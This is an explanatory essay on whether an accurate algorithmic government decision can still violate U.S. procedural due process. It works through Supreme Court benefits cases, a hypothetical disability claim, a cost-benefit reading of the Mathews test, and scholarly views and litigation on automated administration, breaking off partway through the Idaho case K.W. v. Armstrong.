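# Can an accurate algorithmic decision violate procedural due process?

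## The question and the constitutional background

Procedural due process is the U.S. constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. The rule comes from the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states. Its core requirements are notice and a chance to be heard, so the government must tell the person what it proposes to do and why, and let them respond. Judges developed most of the doctrine with caseworkers, examiners and hearing officers in mind. Agencies now also use software to sort and score cases, and sometimes to make automated decisions, which are decisions about a particular person made without human judgement in that case. Some of this software may make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces. Can a correct decision from a usually correct system still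 violate due process because of how the government reached it, or because no accountable person made it?

### A running case

In a hypothetical case, an agency has 10,000 claims for disability benefits to decide. Its staff get 12% of such claims wrong, so 1,200 people would either be denied money the law gives them or receive money it does not. Its software gets 4% wrong, or 400 people, so the agency switches to the software. The software correctly refuses one claimant because, on the true facts of her health and work history, she does not meet the legal definition of disability, although she believes that she does.

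Her case continues in three versions. In the silent refusal, she gets a letter telling her only that her claim has failed. In the automated appeal, the letter explains the grounds in terms she can follow, and she can send in evidence and argument, but another program decides the appeal and no person ever looks at her file. In the unread signature, an official signs the refusal without studying it. The example deliberately gives the software a lower error rate than the staff, because if it made more mistakes than they do, nobody would need to ask whether accuracy is enough.

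The federal government's inventory of its AI uses gives a rough idea of how common systems like the one in the example are, although it doesn't count decisions about people. Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, of which 1,818 had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Government Executive (2026) reported that the inventory, last updated on April 14, 2026, classes 445 uses, or about one in eight, as "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these. An agency may run a high-impact use only if it follows certain minimum risk-management practices. A use can be classed as high-impact whether the software makes the decision or only advises the official who does.

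Global Government Forum put the previous year's total at 1,757, which would mean the total more than doubled, but part of the growth is probably better record-keeping. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the rise probably came from both improved reporting and new uses, and also from NASA, whose list had grown enormously. Most listed uses were still in pilots or earlier stages, and agencies varied widely in what they disclosed as high-impact. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which set the rules for the inventory, let agencies certify some off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each use, but required them to list every high-impact use individually. The count of 445 high-impact uses is therefore more useful here than the total,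 if agencies applied the label consistently. The inventory excludes state and local agencies, which run many benefit programs.

### When due process applies

Many unfair refusals raise no due process issue. A due process claim requires, among other things, that the government acted, so a private employer whose program rejects a job applicant may break other laws but ordinarily does not violate due process.

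The person must also stand to lose a protected interest in life, liberty or property. If a statute promises a benefit to everyone who qualifies, a recipient's claim to keep receiving it counts as property, even if the government calls the benefit a privilege. The claimant in the running case is applying for the first time, whereas the leading Supreme Court decisions on benefits concerned people who were already receiving them. Whether an applicant has the same protection is a separate legal question. The example assumes that she does, because otherwise the Constitution would not require any procedure, whether a person or a machine decided her claim.

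Finally, the government must be deciding about particular people, not making a general rule. Courts still draw this distinction from two old Denver tax disputes, which Zoldan (2023) compares in *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing*. In the earlier dispute, the city paved a group of streets and planned to charge the owners of the adjoining lots. The city clerk invited written objections and promised that the council would hear and decide them before setting the charge. The owners filed a long protest, arguing among other things that the charges on individual lots exceeded the benefit to those lots. The council then met in a special session without telling the owners, recorded that nobody had objected to how the cost was divided, and approved that division.

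In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), Justice William Moody wrote for the Supreme Court that a chance to file objections was not enough. A hearing had to include the right to support one's case "by argument however brief" and, if need be, by informal proof. The Court declared the charge void and found it unnecessary to decide whether the city had overcharged the corner lots.

Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state board's order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, although the board had heard from no one first. The Court reasoned that everyone in the city was in the same position, and that government could not go on if each of them had a right to argue. In a passage that Zoldan quotes, the Court said their protection lay in "their power, immediate or remote,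 over those who make the rule." It distinguished the paving case because that case involved few people, who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds."

Software is hard to place on either side of this line. Its designers decide once how it will treat a medical report or a gap in employment, and that choice applies to all 10,000 claims, much as the 40% applied to every lot in Denver. Yet the refusal rests on one woman's records. Zoldan notes that the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron observed in 2008 that automated systems are hard to fit into the traditional classification. The claimant in the running case is better grouped with the paving-district owners, because the agency is applying a legal standard to her health and work history and would have to consider those facts whatever tool it used. The program's design may still be a general rule, over which nobody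 has a right to a hearing. That could leave a gap in protection, because a claimant refused because of a design flaw would have to challenge the design to dispute her own result.

### What the Supreme Court has required for benefits

Once due process applies, the question is how much procedure the government owes. The U.S. Supreme Court set a demanding standard in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The plaintiffs were New York City residents whose welfare payments the authorities had cut off or were about to cut off. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint, apparently without anyone determining whether he used drugs.

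After the suits began, the city adopted a procedure. A caseworker with doubts about someone's eligibility had to discuss them with the recipient, and could then recommend termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record. The recipient could support that request with a written statement. If the higher official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. A hearing with oral evidence and cross-examination came only after payments had stopped.

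The recipients already had notice, reasons and several layers of human review, but Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, found this inadequate. Recipients could not appear before or speak to the official who made the final decision, and they could not question the witnesses against them. Many could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and a written statement did not let them adjust their argument to whatever the official seemed to think important. A hearing after the cutoff came too late, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for it.

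The agency therefore had to do the following before it stopped payments:

- give timely notice, with detailed reasons;
- let the recipient present evidence and argument orally and confront adverse witnesses;
- allow the recipient to bring a lawyer, though it need not supply one;
- base the decision solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing;
- state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind it, without having to write a full opinion;
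- provide an impartial decision-maker.

On the last requirement, Brennan added that some earlier involvement in the case would not necessarily disqualify a welfare official, but that the official should not have taken part in making the determination under review. If an automated appeal runs a copy of the program that refused the claim, it is hard to see how the appeal differs from asking the same official the same question twice.

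Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying, until it had held a hearing, money that it "does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe." This was a fair description of the ruling's effect, because every recipient facing termination had a right to a hearing, including those whom the caseworkers had judged correctly. Brennan wrote for the majority that the hearing before termination had "one function only", to test the department's grounds so as to protect the recipient from an erroneous cutoff. Giving everyone a hearing is consistent with that purpose. An agency cannot know beforehand which of its terminations are erroneous, so even a court concerned only with preventing errors would have to extend the hearing to everyone.

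Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court was less demanding. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and offered him time to submit more information. Eldridge answered that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. The agency confirmed its finding, and in July the Social Security Administration told him that payments would end after that month.

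Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration, then requested a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally gone to court. Instead, he sued immediately, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped. Two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, six to two, holding that the existing procedures satisfied due process.

Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion supplied what lawyers now call the Mathews test, which courts normally use to decide how much procedure the government owes. A court weighs three factors:

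1. the private interest that the government's action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra procedure would cost.

Powell stated these factors in words, though some writers have since turned them into a cost-benefit formula. On the private interest, he accepted that a mistaken termination could cause real hardship, since a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. But disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and a worker who lost them might have other income or qualify for other public help. On the risk of error, he reasoned that disability cases depended mostly on medical reports, which doctors could present well in writing, whereas welfare cases often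 depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. He treated the success rate of appeals as relevant but not decisive. On the government's interest, he expected most recipients to demand a hearing if their benefits would continue until they got one.

Brennan, now in dissent, called the assumption of limited hardship speculative. He pointed out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, Eldridge, his wife and their children lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and all had to sleep in one bed.

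The second factor makes *Mathews* the natural starting point for arguing that accurate software satisfies the Constitution. In the running case, the software cuts the error rate by two thirds. But the procedure that the Supreme Court approved included much more than an accurate verdict. The agency gave Eldridge its reasons, let his representative inspect the whole file, and let him respond before the payments stopped. A full hearing was available later. Powell also quoted an earlier opinion that described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it." Whether a person had to make the decision was not in dispute, since a physician and a trained evaluator had made it.

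### Two questions and three views

Arguments about automated government often confuse two questions, whether a correct decision can be procedurally defective and whether the defect can lie in who, or what, made it. The silent refusal can raise the first question without any machine, since a human clerk could have sent the same bare letter and the claimant would have the same complaint. In the automated appeal, she has reasons and a way to fight the refusal, so her remaining objection is mostly to the absence of a person. The unread signature is harder to classify because an official is formally responsible but has exercised no judgement. Anyone who insists on human decisions therefore has to specify what the human must do.

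Someone who thinks that a correct result leaves this claimant nothing to complain about cannot object, in her case, that a machine produced it. But a person can think that the silent refusal wrongs her and still accept the use of software, provided that the claimant gets reasons and a real appeal.

There are three main positions. On the accuracy view, the government satisfies due process mainly by using procedures that keep errors low at reasonable cost. On the contestability view, due process depends mainly on notice, intelligible reasons and an effective challenge, whether a person or a machine decides. On the human-decision view, some decisions must come from an answerable person, meaning someone who commits to the decision, can be asked to justify it and takes responsibility for it, even if a machine would be more accurate. If refusing a disability claim is one of those decisions, the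 silent refusal wrongs the claimant on both the contestability and human-decision views, but the two views differ on the automated appeal.

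## The view that accuracy is the main test

The clearest judicial statement of the accuracy view is in *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979). Prisoners argued that the state's parole board owed them fuller hearings and a summary of the evidence behind each refusal. The Supreme Court rejected both demands. It said that the function of legal process in fact-finding is "to minimize the risk of erroneous decisions", and that a formal hearing for every prisoner would reduce that risk by a negligible amount at best. The limit to fact-finding matters because parole boards also predict behaviour and exercise discretion, where it is harder to say what would count as an error.

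Accuracy here means the accuracy of the whole system. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq notes that the Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct result, even when reviewing death sentences. A process satisfies the Constitution if it keeps errors across all its cases to an acceptable level. On this reading, an agency's mistaken refusal does not by itself give the claimant a due process claim. But if the agency decides by tossing a coin, even a claimant it correctly refuses has a claim, because coin tosses produce far too many errors.

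The moral case for the view is that a less accurate system would harm people. In the running case, going back to staff decisions would add 800 errors for every 10,000 claims, and some of the people affected would go without rent or medicine although the law entitles them to help. The claimant who wants a person to decide would get the same refusal from a competent official. Anyone who defends human decisions has to explain why that claimant's interest in who decides outweighs other people's interest in getting the help they are entitled to.

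### The Mathews balance as an inequality

The Mathews test fits this way of thinking if a court applies it to one safeguard at a time. Let p₀ be the chance of a wrong decision without the safeguard, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss that a wrong decision causes, and C the cost of the safeguard per case. The government owes the safeguard when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The left side is the value of avoiding the errors that the safeguard prevents. Mathews refers only to wrongful deprivations, but the figures below give wrongful refusals and wrongful awards equal weight to keep the sums simple.

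Suppose an error causes an average loss of $10,000. Moving from staff to software cuts the error rate from 12% to 4%, which saves an average of 0.08 × $10,000, or $800 a claim. The agency should therefore switch unless the software costs over $800 a claim more than the staff, and it will probably cost less than they do. Now suppose a hearing costs $500 and catches half of the remaining errors, and a letter of reasons costs $2 and leads to the correction of ten errors in 10,000 claims.

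| Safeguard | Error rate without it | Error rate with it | Value per claim | Cost per claim | Does the government owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing after a staff decision | 12% | 6% | $600 | $500 | Yes |
| Hearing after a software decision | 4% | 2% | $200 | $500 | No |
| Letter of reasons after a software decision | 4% | 3.9% | $10 | $2 | Yes |

The hearing is equally good at catching errors in the first two rows, but there are fewer errors to catch once the agency uses software. Even a hearing that caught every remaining error would be worth only $400 a claim and would fail the test. The letter of reasons does better because it costs so little that leading to the correction of three errors in 10,000 claims would cover its cost. The silent refusal is therefore probably unlawful on the accuracy view too, even though a letter would not change this claimant's result. The signature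 of an official who signs without reading has no value on this test, since it prevents no errors. An automated appeal has value only if the second program catches mistakes that the first one makes.

These answers depend heavily on L, the average loss, which can be large, as when Eldridge's family lost their home after his benefits stopped. If L is $30,000, the hearing after a software decision is worth $600, and the government must provide it after all. Courts seldom have such figures. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) calls Mathews notorious for telling judges to balance interests and costs that have no common measure and are hard to estimate. The inequality is therefore more useful for identifying which facts would change the answer than for calculating it.

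It also shows that an agency does not have to treat every claim the same way. Suppose 300 of the software's 400 errors are among 1,000 claims it scores close to the line between award and refusal. The error rate in that group is 30%, so a hearing that catches half the errors is worth $1,500 and easily passes. Huq considers a narrow right to human review along these lines and doubts that it would help, partly because reviewers can introduce new errors.

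### The human alternative

Real officials disagree to a surprising degree, though people who object to software sometimes compare it with an ideal official. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. They cite a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

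Those two figures imply a lot of error, even if nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. With random assignment and enough cases, both judges should see about the same share of deserving applicants. If that share were 50%, the first judge would be wrong in at least 45% of cases and the second in at least 38%. Whatever the share, the two error rates must add up to at least 83 percentage points, so they average at least 41.5%. This calculation assumes that each case has one right answer. Asylum law leaves judges some discretion, which could excuse part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

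Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite 2011 research showing that disability decisions also differ markedly from one official to another. They list fatigue, selective attention to confirming evidence and racial bias among the weaknesses of human judgement, and argue that software should be compared with the existing process, including its faults. They expect an automated system that makes fewer errors and runs more efficiently to pass the Mathews test quite easily. They add that due process might eventually require government to use algorithms where these give fairer and more consistent decisions than people can.

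However, consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Error consists of both noise and bias, which is a tendency to err in the same direction. A program that treats identical files identically has no noise between judges, but it can still be wrong about everyone. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud accused nearly 40,000 applicants, with an error rate of 93%. Coglianese and Lai themselves argue that agencies should not automate unless they can state the goal precisely, have enough data, and know that the data fit the people whose cases the system will decide.

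Coglianese later named this position in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that people should be able to insist on the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and predicts that calls for a right to a human decision may in time give way to calls for a right to a machine decision. As evidence that people can like automated procedures, he cites eBay, whose customers are more likely to return after using its automated dispute tool than if they had never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about government decisions, because customers who dislike eBay's procedures can shop elsewhere and the stakes are usually small.

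### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq offers the fullest argument that the law should not guarantee a human decision-maker. He limits it to high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare, bail and parole, and excludes much of what civil and criminal trials decide. People design, train and test every program, so a right to a human decision would add something only if it required a person to step in after the software has classified the individual. Huq then examines four possible grounds for such a right.

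Accuracy across the population is the most obvious measure, and he finds that the evidence usually favours software over officials for tasks either could do. He considers it a serious wrong if a program's errors fall more heavily on one racial group. But giving the decisions back to officials does not solve the problem, because they can make more errors than the program, with the same racial disparity.

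The affected person's interests look like a more promising basis for a right to human review. She may value taking part for its own sake, or she may know something that the decision-maker does not. Huq doubts that American law gives much weight to taking part as such. Even a criminal defendant's right to counsel mostly protects the choice of who will speak for him. Huq answers arguments from dignity and mercy separately. To address the argument about information, he discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq finds the story troubling, but he does not think it justifies a right to human review for everyone. He argues that such a right would use up resources, could increase errors, and would often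 be pointless because the law fixes in advance which facts count. If a program lacks a relevant kind of information, he thinks the agency should add it for everyone instead of waiting for individuals to complain.

This last argument works for missing kinds of information, but less well for false entries. Taylor's complaint was about an error in her check, not an unusual fact that the rules ignored. A list can include every relevant kind of fact and still contain a false entry, and often only the person concerned would notice. An audit can estimate how many people have false entries without identifying most of them.

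The right might instead rest on the quality of the state's reasoning. Huq answers that officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He says software does have reasons behind it, because its designers chose its goals and data with a purpose before any case arose. But the designers' reasons are general. They might explain why the program considers gaps in employment without revealing that it mistook a year of illness for a year of choosing not to work.

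Finally, human decisions might benefit society as a whole. They slow the state down, guard against blind trust in machines, leave room for the law to develop, and might limit the power of whoever controls the data. Huq shares some of these worries but thinks an individual right is a poor tool for dealing with them, since it depends on scattered and often vulnerable people choosing to use it. Regular audits would be a better check on blind trust, and it would be better to tackle concentrated power directly.

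He concludes that none of the four grounds supports a general right to a human decision. He still thinks machines are unsuitable where data are scarce, where there is no sound measure of what is being predicted, or where the decision has an ethical element. He was writing in 2020 about programs that mostly produced predictions. Current systems can read a file and write an argument, so some of the technical limits he describes are out of date, but his replies to the four grounds mostly do not rely on those limits.

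### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. A tool meets his basic standard if it does not rely on flawed training data and otherwise performs as well as is common in the industry. This standard is loose, and it is weak if the whole industry performs badly.

In statistics, calibration has a narrower meaning, which is that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 claims a 70% chance of meeting the legal definition of disability. The scores are calibrated at that level if about 700 of the claims meet it, and too high if only 500 do.

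A program can be calibrated in this sense and still be useless. If 40% of all applicants qualify, a program that gives everyone a score of 40% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one applicant from another. Calibration is also compatible with unequal treatment. Suppose that the software refuses everyone who scores below 50%, and that there are two groups of 1,000 applicants:

- In group A, 500 people score 80% and 500 score 20%. With perfect calibration, 500 people qualify, and the software wrongly refuses 100 of them, or 20%.
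- In group B, 200 people score 80% and 800 score 20%. Here 320 people qualify, and the software wrongly refuses 160 of them, or 50%.

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but a qualified person in group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused. Huq notes that the common measures of error cannot all be equal across groups at once. He treats this as a problem of equality, separate from accuracy, and a right to calibration would not solve it.

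Huq leaves a fuller account of the right, including how it would be enforced, to other work. A court could first order the agency to produce its performance data, then have qualified examiners decide a random sample of claims again, using the full files but not the software's scores. If the true error rate is 4%, a sample of 1,000 claims would normally put the estimate within about 1.2 percentage points. Good enough examiners would be hard to find. If they were wrong 12% of the time, like the ordinary staff, and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, they would disagree with the software in about 15% of cases, although it was wrong in only 4%. So the court would have to pay for much more careful decisions than the agency usually makes. If the software failed the test, the court could order the agency to repair it and reconsider the affected claims.

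The first step has some precedent. *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal case in Missouri, concerned a food-assistance agency that denied people benefits for missing interviews, even though its understaffed offices had made interviews almost impossible to schedule. Ho and colleagues report that the judge ordered the agency to measure and disclose its average telephone waiting times and the share of denials due to missed interviews. These figures concern access to the agency, and checking whether its decisions are right would be much harder. The federal litigation over Michigan's fraud software went less well for the claimants. According to Ho and colleagues, it came to focus on the exact wording of notices, and judges paid little attention to how the state had designed and supervised the system.

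Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests an approach that would require less of judges. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and successive versions. Courts would check whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer to the agency if it had. A sufficiently important update would count as a change in the rule the system applies and would require new procedure. The proposal concerns administrative law generally, but a court could use the same file to decide a due process claim, in which case it would matter a great deal who set the standards.

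Measuring accuracy this way requires a right answer to compare with the software's output, and many legal questions have no agreed answer. For these, Eugene Volokh proposed in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that an AI judge be assessed by whether its written opinions persuade expert readers. The readers would compare its opinions with those of human judges without knowing which were which, and the AI's opinions would be good enough if they did at least as well as the average judge's. In Volokh's view, how the AI produced them would not matter, just as patients care more about whether a diagnosis is right than about how the doctor's brain works. But an opinion can be persuasive because it leaves out an awkward fact, and readers may not notice unless they also see the record and both sides' arguments.

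### Managing the whole system

Hearings correct mistakes only for people who ask for them. In "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974), the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that welfare agencies could not rely on hearings to make their decisions accurate. He thought an agency should instead set standards for accuracy and speed, measure its own performance, and change its practices when it falls short. Marcus and colleagues explain that this approach makes accuracy the agency's responsibility rather than the claimant's. If an agency refuses a disabled woman because she presented her evidence badly, it has made an error, because its job is to pay the people the law covers. The Social Security Administration now does something similar by reviewing random samples of disability decisions and using the findings to train its staff.

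Ho and colleagues at Stanford conclude that adopting AI for benefits decisions without evaluating it probably violates due process. A court applying Mathews must estimate the risk of error, and an agency that has never tested its software cannot say what that risk is. The evaluation should compare the software with the officials it would replace, since a 4% error rate is an improvement if the officials' rate is 12% but not if it is 1%. Officials can also perform poorly. In 2023, agencies handled nearly half of their food-assistance denials improperly or gave inadequate notice.

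Their best evidence that government can do this comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) telephone help line. Government auditors began testing its answers in the late 1970s and found about 87% correct. After years of argument over the auditors' methods, the IRS built its own testing system in 1988. For 2023, it reported 90.4% accuracy on tax-law questions. The IRS also tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the auditors found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused more funding until the IRS did further testing. The example concerns advice, which is easier to score than a disability decision, but it shows that an agency can test people and software together for decades.

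A testing requirement could also do harm if it applied only to AI, because an agency could avoid it by keeping a bad manual process that nobody had measured. Ho and colleagues recognise this and recommend lighter tests for low-risk tools and small pilots. They also concede that no existing law expressly requires the full evaluation they want, so courts would have to infer the duty from Mathews and other general rules.

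*The New Due Process* extends Mashaw's idea to state courts. Marcus and colleagues describe debt cases in which a bank or debt buyer sues, the defendant never responds, and the court enters judgment without anyone testing the claim. California law requires the creditor to file certain documents first. Los Angeles County's main trial court receives about 30,000 requests for such judgments a year. The lawyers it employs to check them have only a few minutes for each and miss errors. An AI tool for checking the documents did well in development, and the court was starting to use it in live cases in the summer of 2026.

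If the tool works as hoped, each check will cost almost nothing. C in the inequality then falls towards zero, so even a small reduction in errors is enough to justify the check. Marcus and colleagues therefore argue that Mathews should make the check a constitutional duty, at least in states that require such documents. Cheap, accurate software thus lowers the value of an expensive hearing, because fewer errors remain, but it also makes automated checks compulsory. Marcus and colleagues worry that courts might stop experimenting if every success could become a constitutional obligation, or that judges might lower the constitutional standard to avoid that result.

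### Could an accurate system do without hearings?

The figures in the table lead to the main objection, which is that this view would let the government refuse people without listening to them, provided that it was almost always right. If hearings matter only because they prevent errors, an accurate enough system could justify abolishing them. At an error rate of 0.1%, with a loss of $10,000 per error, even a perfect hearing would be worth only $10 a claim.

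Some supporters of automation accept much of this. Huq rejects individual human review for the decisions he discusses and would put the effort into audits and better software. He does not think due process clearly requires a person to check a machine's decision, except where the right to a jury applies. Coglianese and Lai would let affected groups question a system's design through public comments or hearings. This would give people a say in how the system works, but not necessarily in their own cases. Yet Coglianese has also argued that the Mathews test neglects the value of listening, and that courts should consider a right to human empathy alongside automated decisions. Volokh's test would allow a machine to replace the judge, but the parties could still present their arguments to it.

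Mashaw does not accept the conclusion. Two years after his article on management, he criticised the Mathews opinion for taking too narrow a view of what procedure is for, and he later looked for a theory of due process based on dignity. Ho and colleagues follow him and want agencies to measure whether people understand and trust the process, as well as whether its results are right. Marcus and colleagues would keep a hearing before a neutral decision-maker at the centre of due process, because quality control cannot satisfy people's interest in telling their own story and controlling their own case. These writers treat accuracy as only one of the things the Constitution requires.

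Someone who cares only about accuracy still has a reason to keep some hearings. An agency learns its error rate by comparing decisions with the truth, and claimants often know things that are not in the file. If nobody could object, the agency would miss false entries like the one in Taylor's case and overestimate the system's accuracy. But a random sample of hearings would be enough for this purpose. The agency could hold hearings for 500 of its 10,000 claimants, use them to estimate and correct its errors, and refuse others without hearing from them. The woman in the running case would then get a hearing only if her file was in the sample.

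## The view that the power to contest a decision is the main test

On the contestability view, each claimant the government refuses must be able to dispute her own refusal, so hearing a random sample of claimants is not enough. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024) defines contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision" and notes that due process often requires it when the government makes decisions about individuals.

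### What a challenge needs

Suppose the software in the running case makes one of its 400 mistakes. A claimant who does qualify was too ill to work for a year, but the software treats that year as one in which she chose not to work, and it refuses her. To get the refusal reversed, she needs:

1. notice that the agency has refused her and that software played a part;
2. the actual grounds, since "insufficient evidence of disability" would not tell her what to dispute, but "no medical reason recorded for a year without work" would;
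3. access to the data and the rule, so that she can find the false entry and see whether correcting it would change the result;
4. a forum with the power to change the result;
5. enough time to use it, including time to get a letter from her doctor.

A failure at any step can defeat the whole challenge. If 80% of the wrongly refused people who reach each step get past it, only about 33% of those who start will get through all five (0.8⁵).

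Landau and colleagues, whose recommendations came out of a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates, add that the agency must be able to reproduce the decision when a claimant challenges it. The same inputs must give the same output, so the agency must keep old versions of the software and records of their settings. Otherwise, an agency that updates its software every month might be unable to find out in June why it refused someone in March. Language models make this harder because they can produce different outputs from the same input.

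Errors can also come from a false record about the person, a wrong rule in the software, poor training data, or an official who misreads the output. A claimant can often spot a false record herself, but she is unlikely to discover a wrong rule without a lawyer or an expert, and many claimants cannot afford either. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to tell the public before they adopt a system, so that advocates can challenge its design. They also want agencies to be ready to abandon a system if people prove unable to contest its decisions.

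Federal policy covers only part of this. In an April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, the White House budget office told agencies to offer people affected by high-impact uses a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". In the 2024 memorandum this replaced, the office had also told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. The newer memorandum has no equivalent general duty, so a person may have an appeal without learning that software was involved. Policies like these are also easy to withdraw. Landau and colleagues hoped to build binding standards on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

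### When code changes the rule

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron made the classic argument that claimants need to see the rule as well as the data. She argues that automated systems both decide individual cases and make general rules, but without the hearings owed in individual cases or the public comment that agencies usually invite on general rules. Programmers unintentionally change policy when they translate it into code.

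Food stamps, the federal program that helps poor people buy food, are an example. The law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron suggests that a programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit, because programmers seldom know much about benefits law and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than the weighing of several factors. The resulting software would appear to apply the statute, and its letters might even cite it, but it would refuse people whom the statute protected.

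Similarly, programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. The state took about two years to fix that rule, although newspapers had reported the problem. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and staff entered fictitious data to get around its errors.

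A patient who appealed might have proved every fact in her file and still lost, because the error was in the limit the program applied. To find it, she would have needed to know that limit and compare it with the law. Citron found that the Colorado and Texas systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so even a willing official might not have been able to tell her what the limit was.

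Citron also thinks that the Mathews test handles such errors badly. Finding a fault in a program has a high fixed cost, but the benefit is spread across many cases. Suppose an expert charges $100,000 to find a faulty rule. For one claimant with $10,000 at stake, the safeguard fails the inequality in the previous section by a wide margin. If the same rule has wrongly refused 500 people, the safeguard costs $200 a person and easily passes. A court that considers one appeal at a time might never order the work. This is a problem for the contestability view as well as for Mathews, since individual challenges are a poor way to find faults that nobody can afford to look for alone. Citron would replace some of the adversarial process with official investigation and quality control, which brings her fairly close to Mashaw.

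### What American courts have decided

In the leading case on secret software, the Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued the Houston school district over its use of "value-added" scores. Between 2011 and 2015, the district rated many of its teachers partly by these scores, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the statewide average. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores by a secret method. In 2012 the district made a low score a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

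The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) favored the teachers. SAS would not reveal its method even to the school district, which did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not recalculate their own. The teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher, could not recalculate them either. The district also told teachers that recalculating one person's score would require paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

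Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), a federal appeals court overturned the controllers' dismissals because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be independently tested, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. Smith thought the teachers' claim was in one respect stronger, since a second laboratory can check a urine sample but nobody outside SAS could check a score. He accepted that the teachers could not force SAS to disclose its trade secrets, but wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

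Smith refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, and the parties then settled, as Education Week (2017) reported. He therefore never finally decided whether the district had violated the Constitution. AFT, the national teachers' union, said the settlement effectively ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

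Smith used "accuracy" narrowly, to mean that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data, not that the scores measured good teaching. The teachers said that the scores were biased and volatile, but Smith held that this would not make them irrational enough to violate a different constitutional rule, which lets governments use "blunt tools". So the district could rely on a crude measure, but probably not on one that teachers could not check. This is about as close as the case law comes to separating the contestability view from the accuracy view. The separation is incomplete because Smith's main concern was that teachers might lose their jobs by mistake, and the district had not shown that its scores were right even in the narrow sense.

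Idaho's case has lasted much longer. The state sets a yearly budget for the home care of each adult with a developmental disability on its Medicaid program. Under the system challenged in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an assessor recorded each person's needs during a visit, and software calculated a budget from the answers. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments. In 2011 the state sent people notices that their budgets had been reduced, without explaining why. The plaintiffs alleged that budgets were cut by up to 40% and that the state had called its formula a trade secret, according to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

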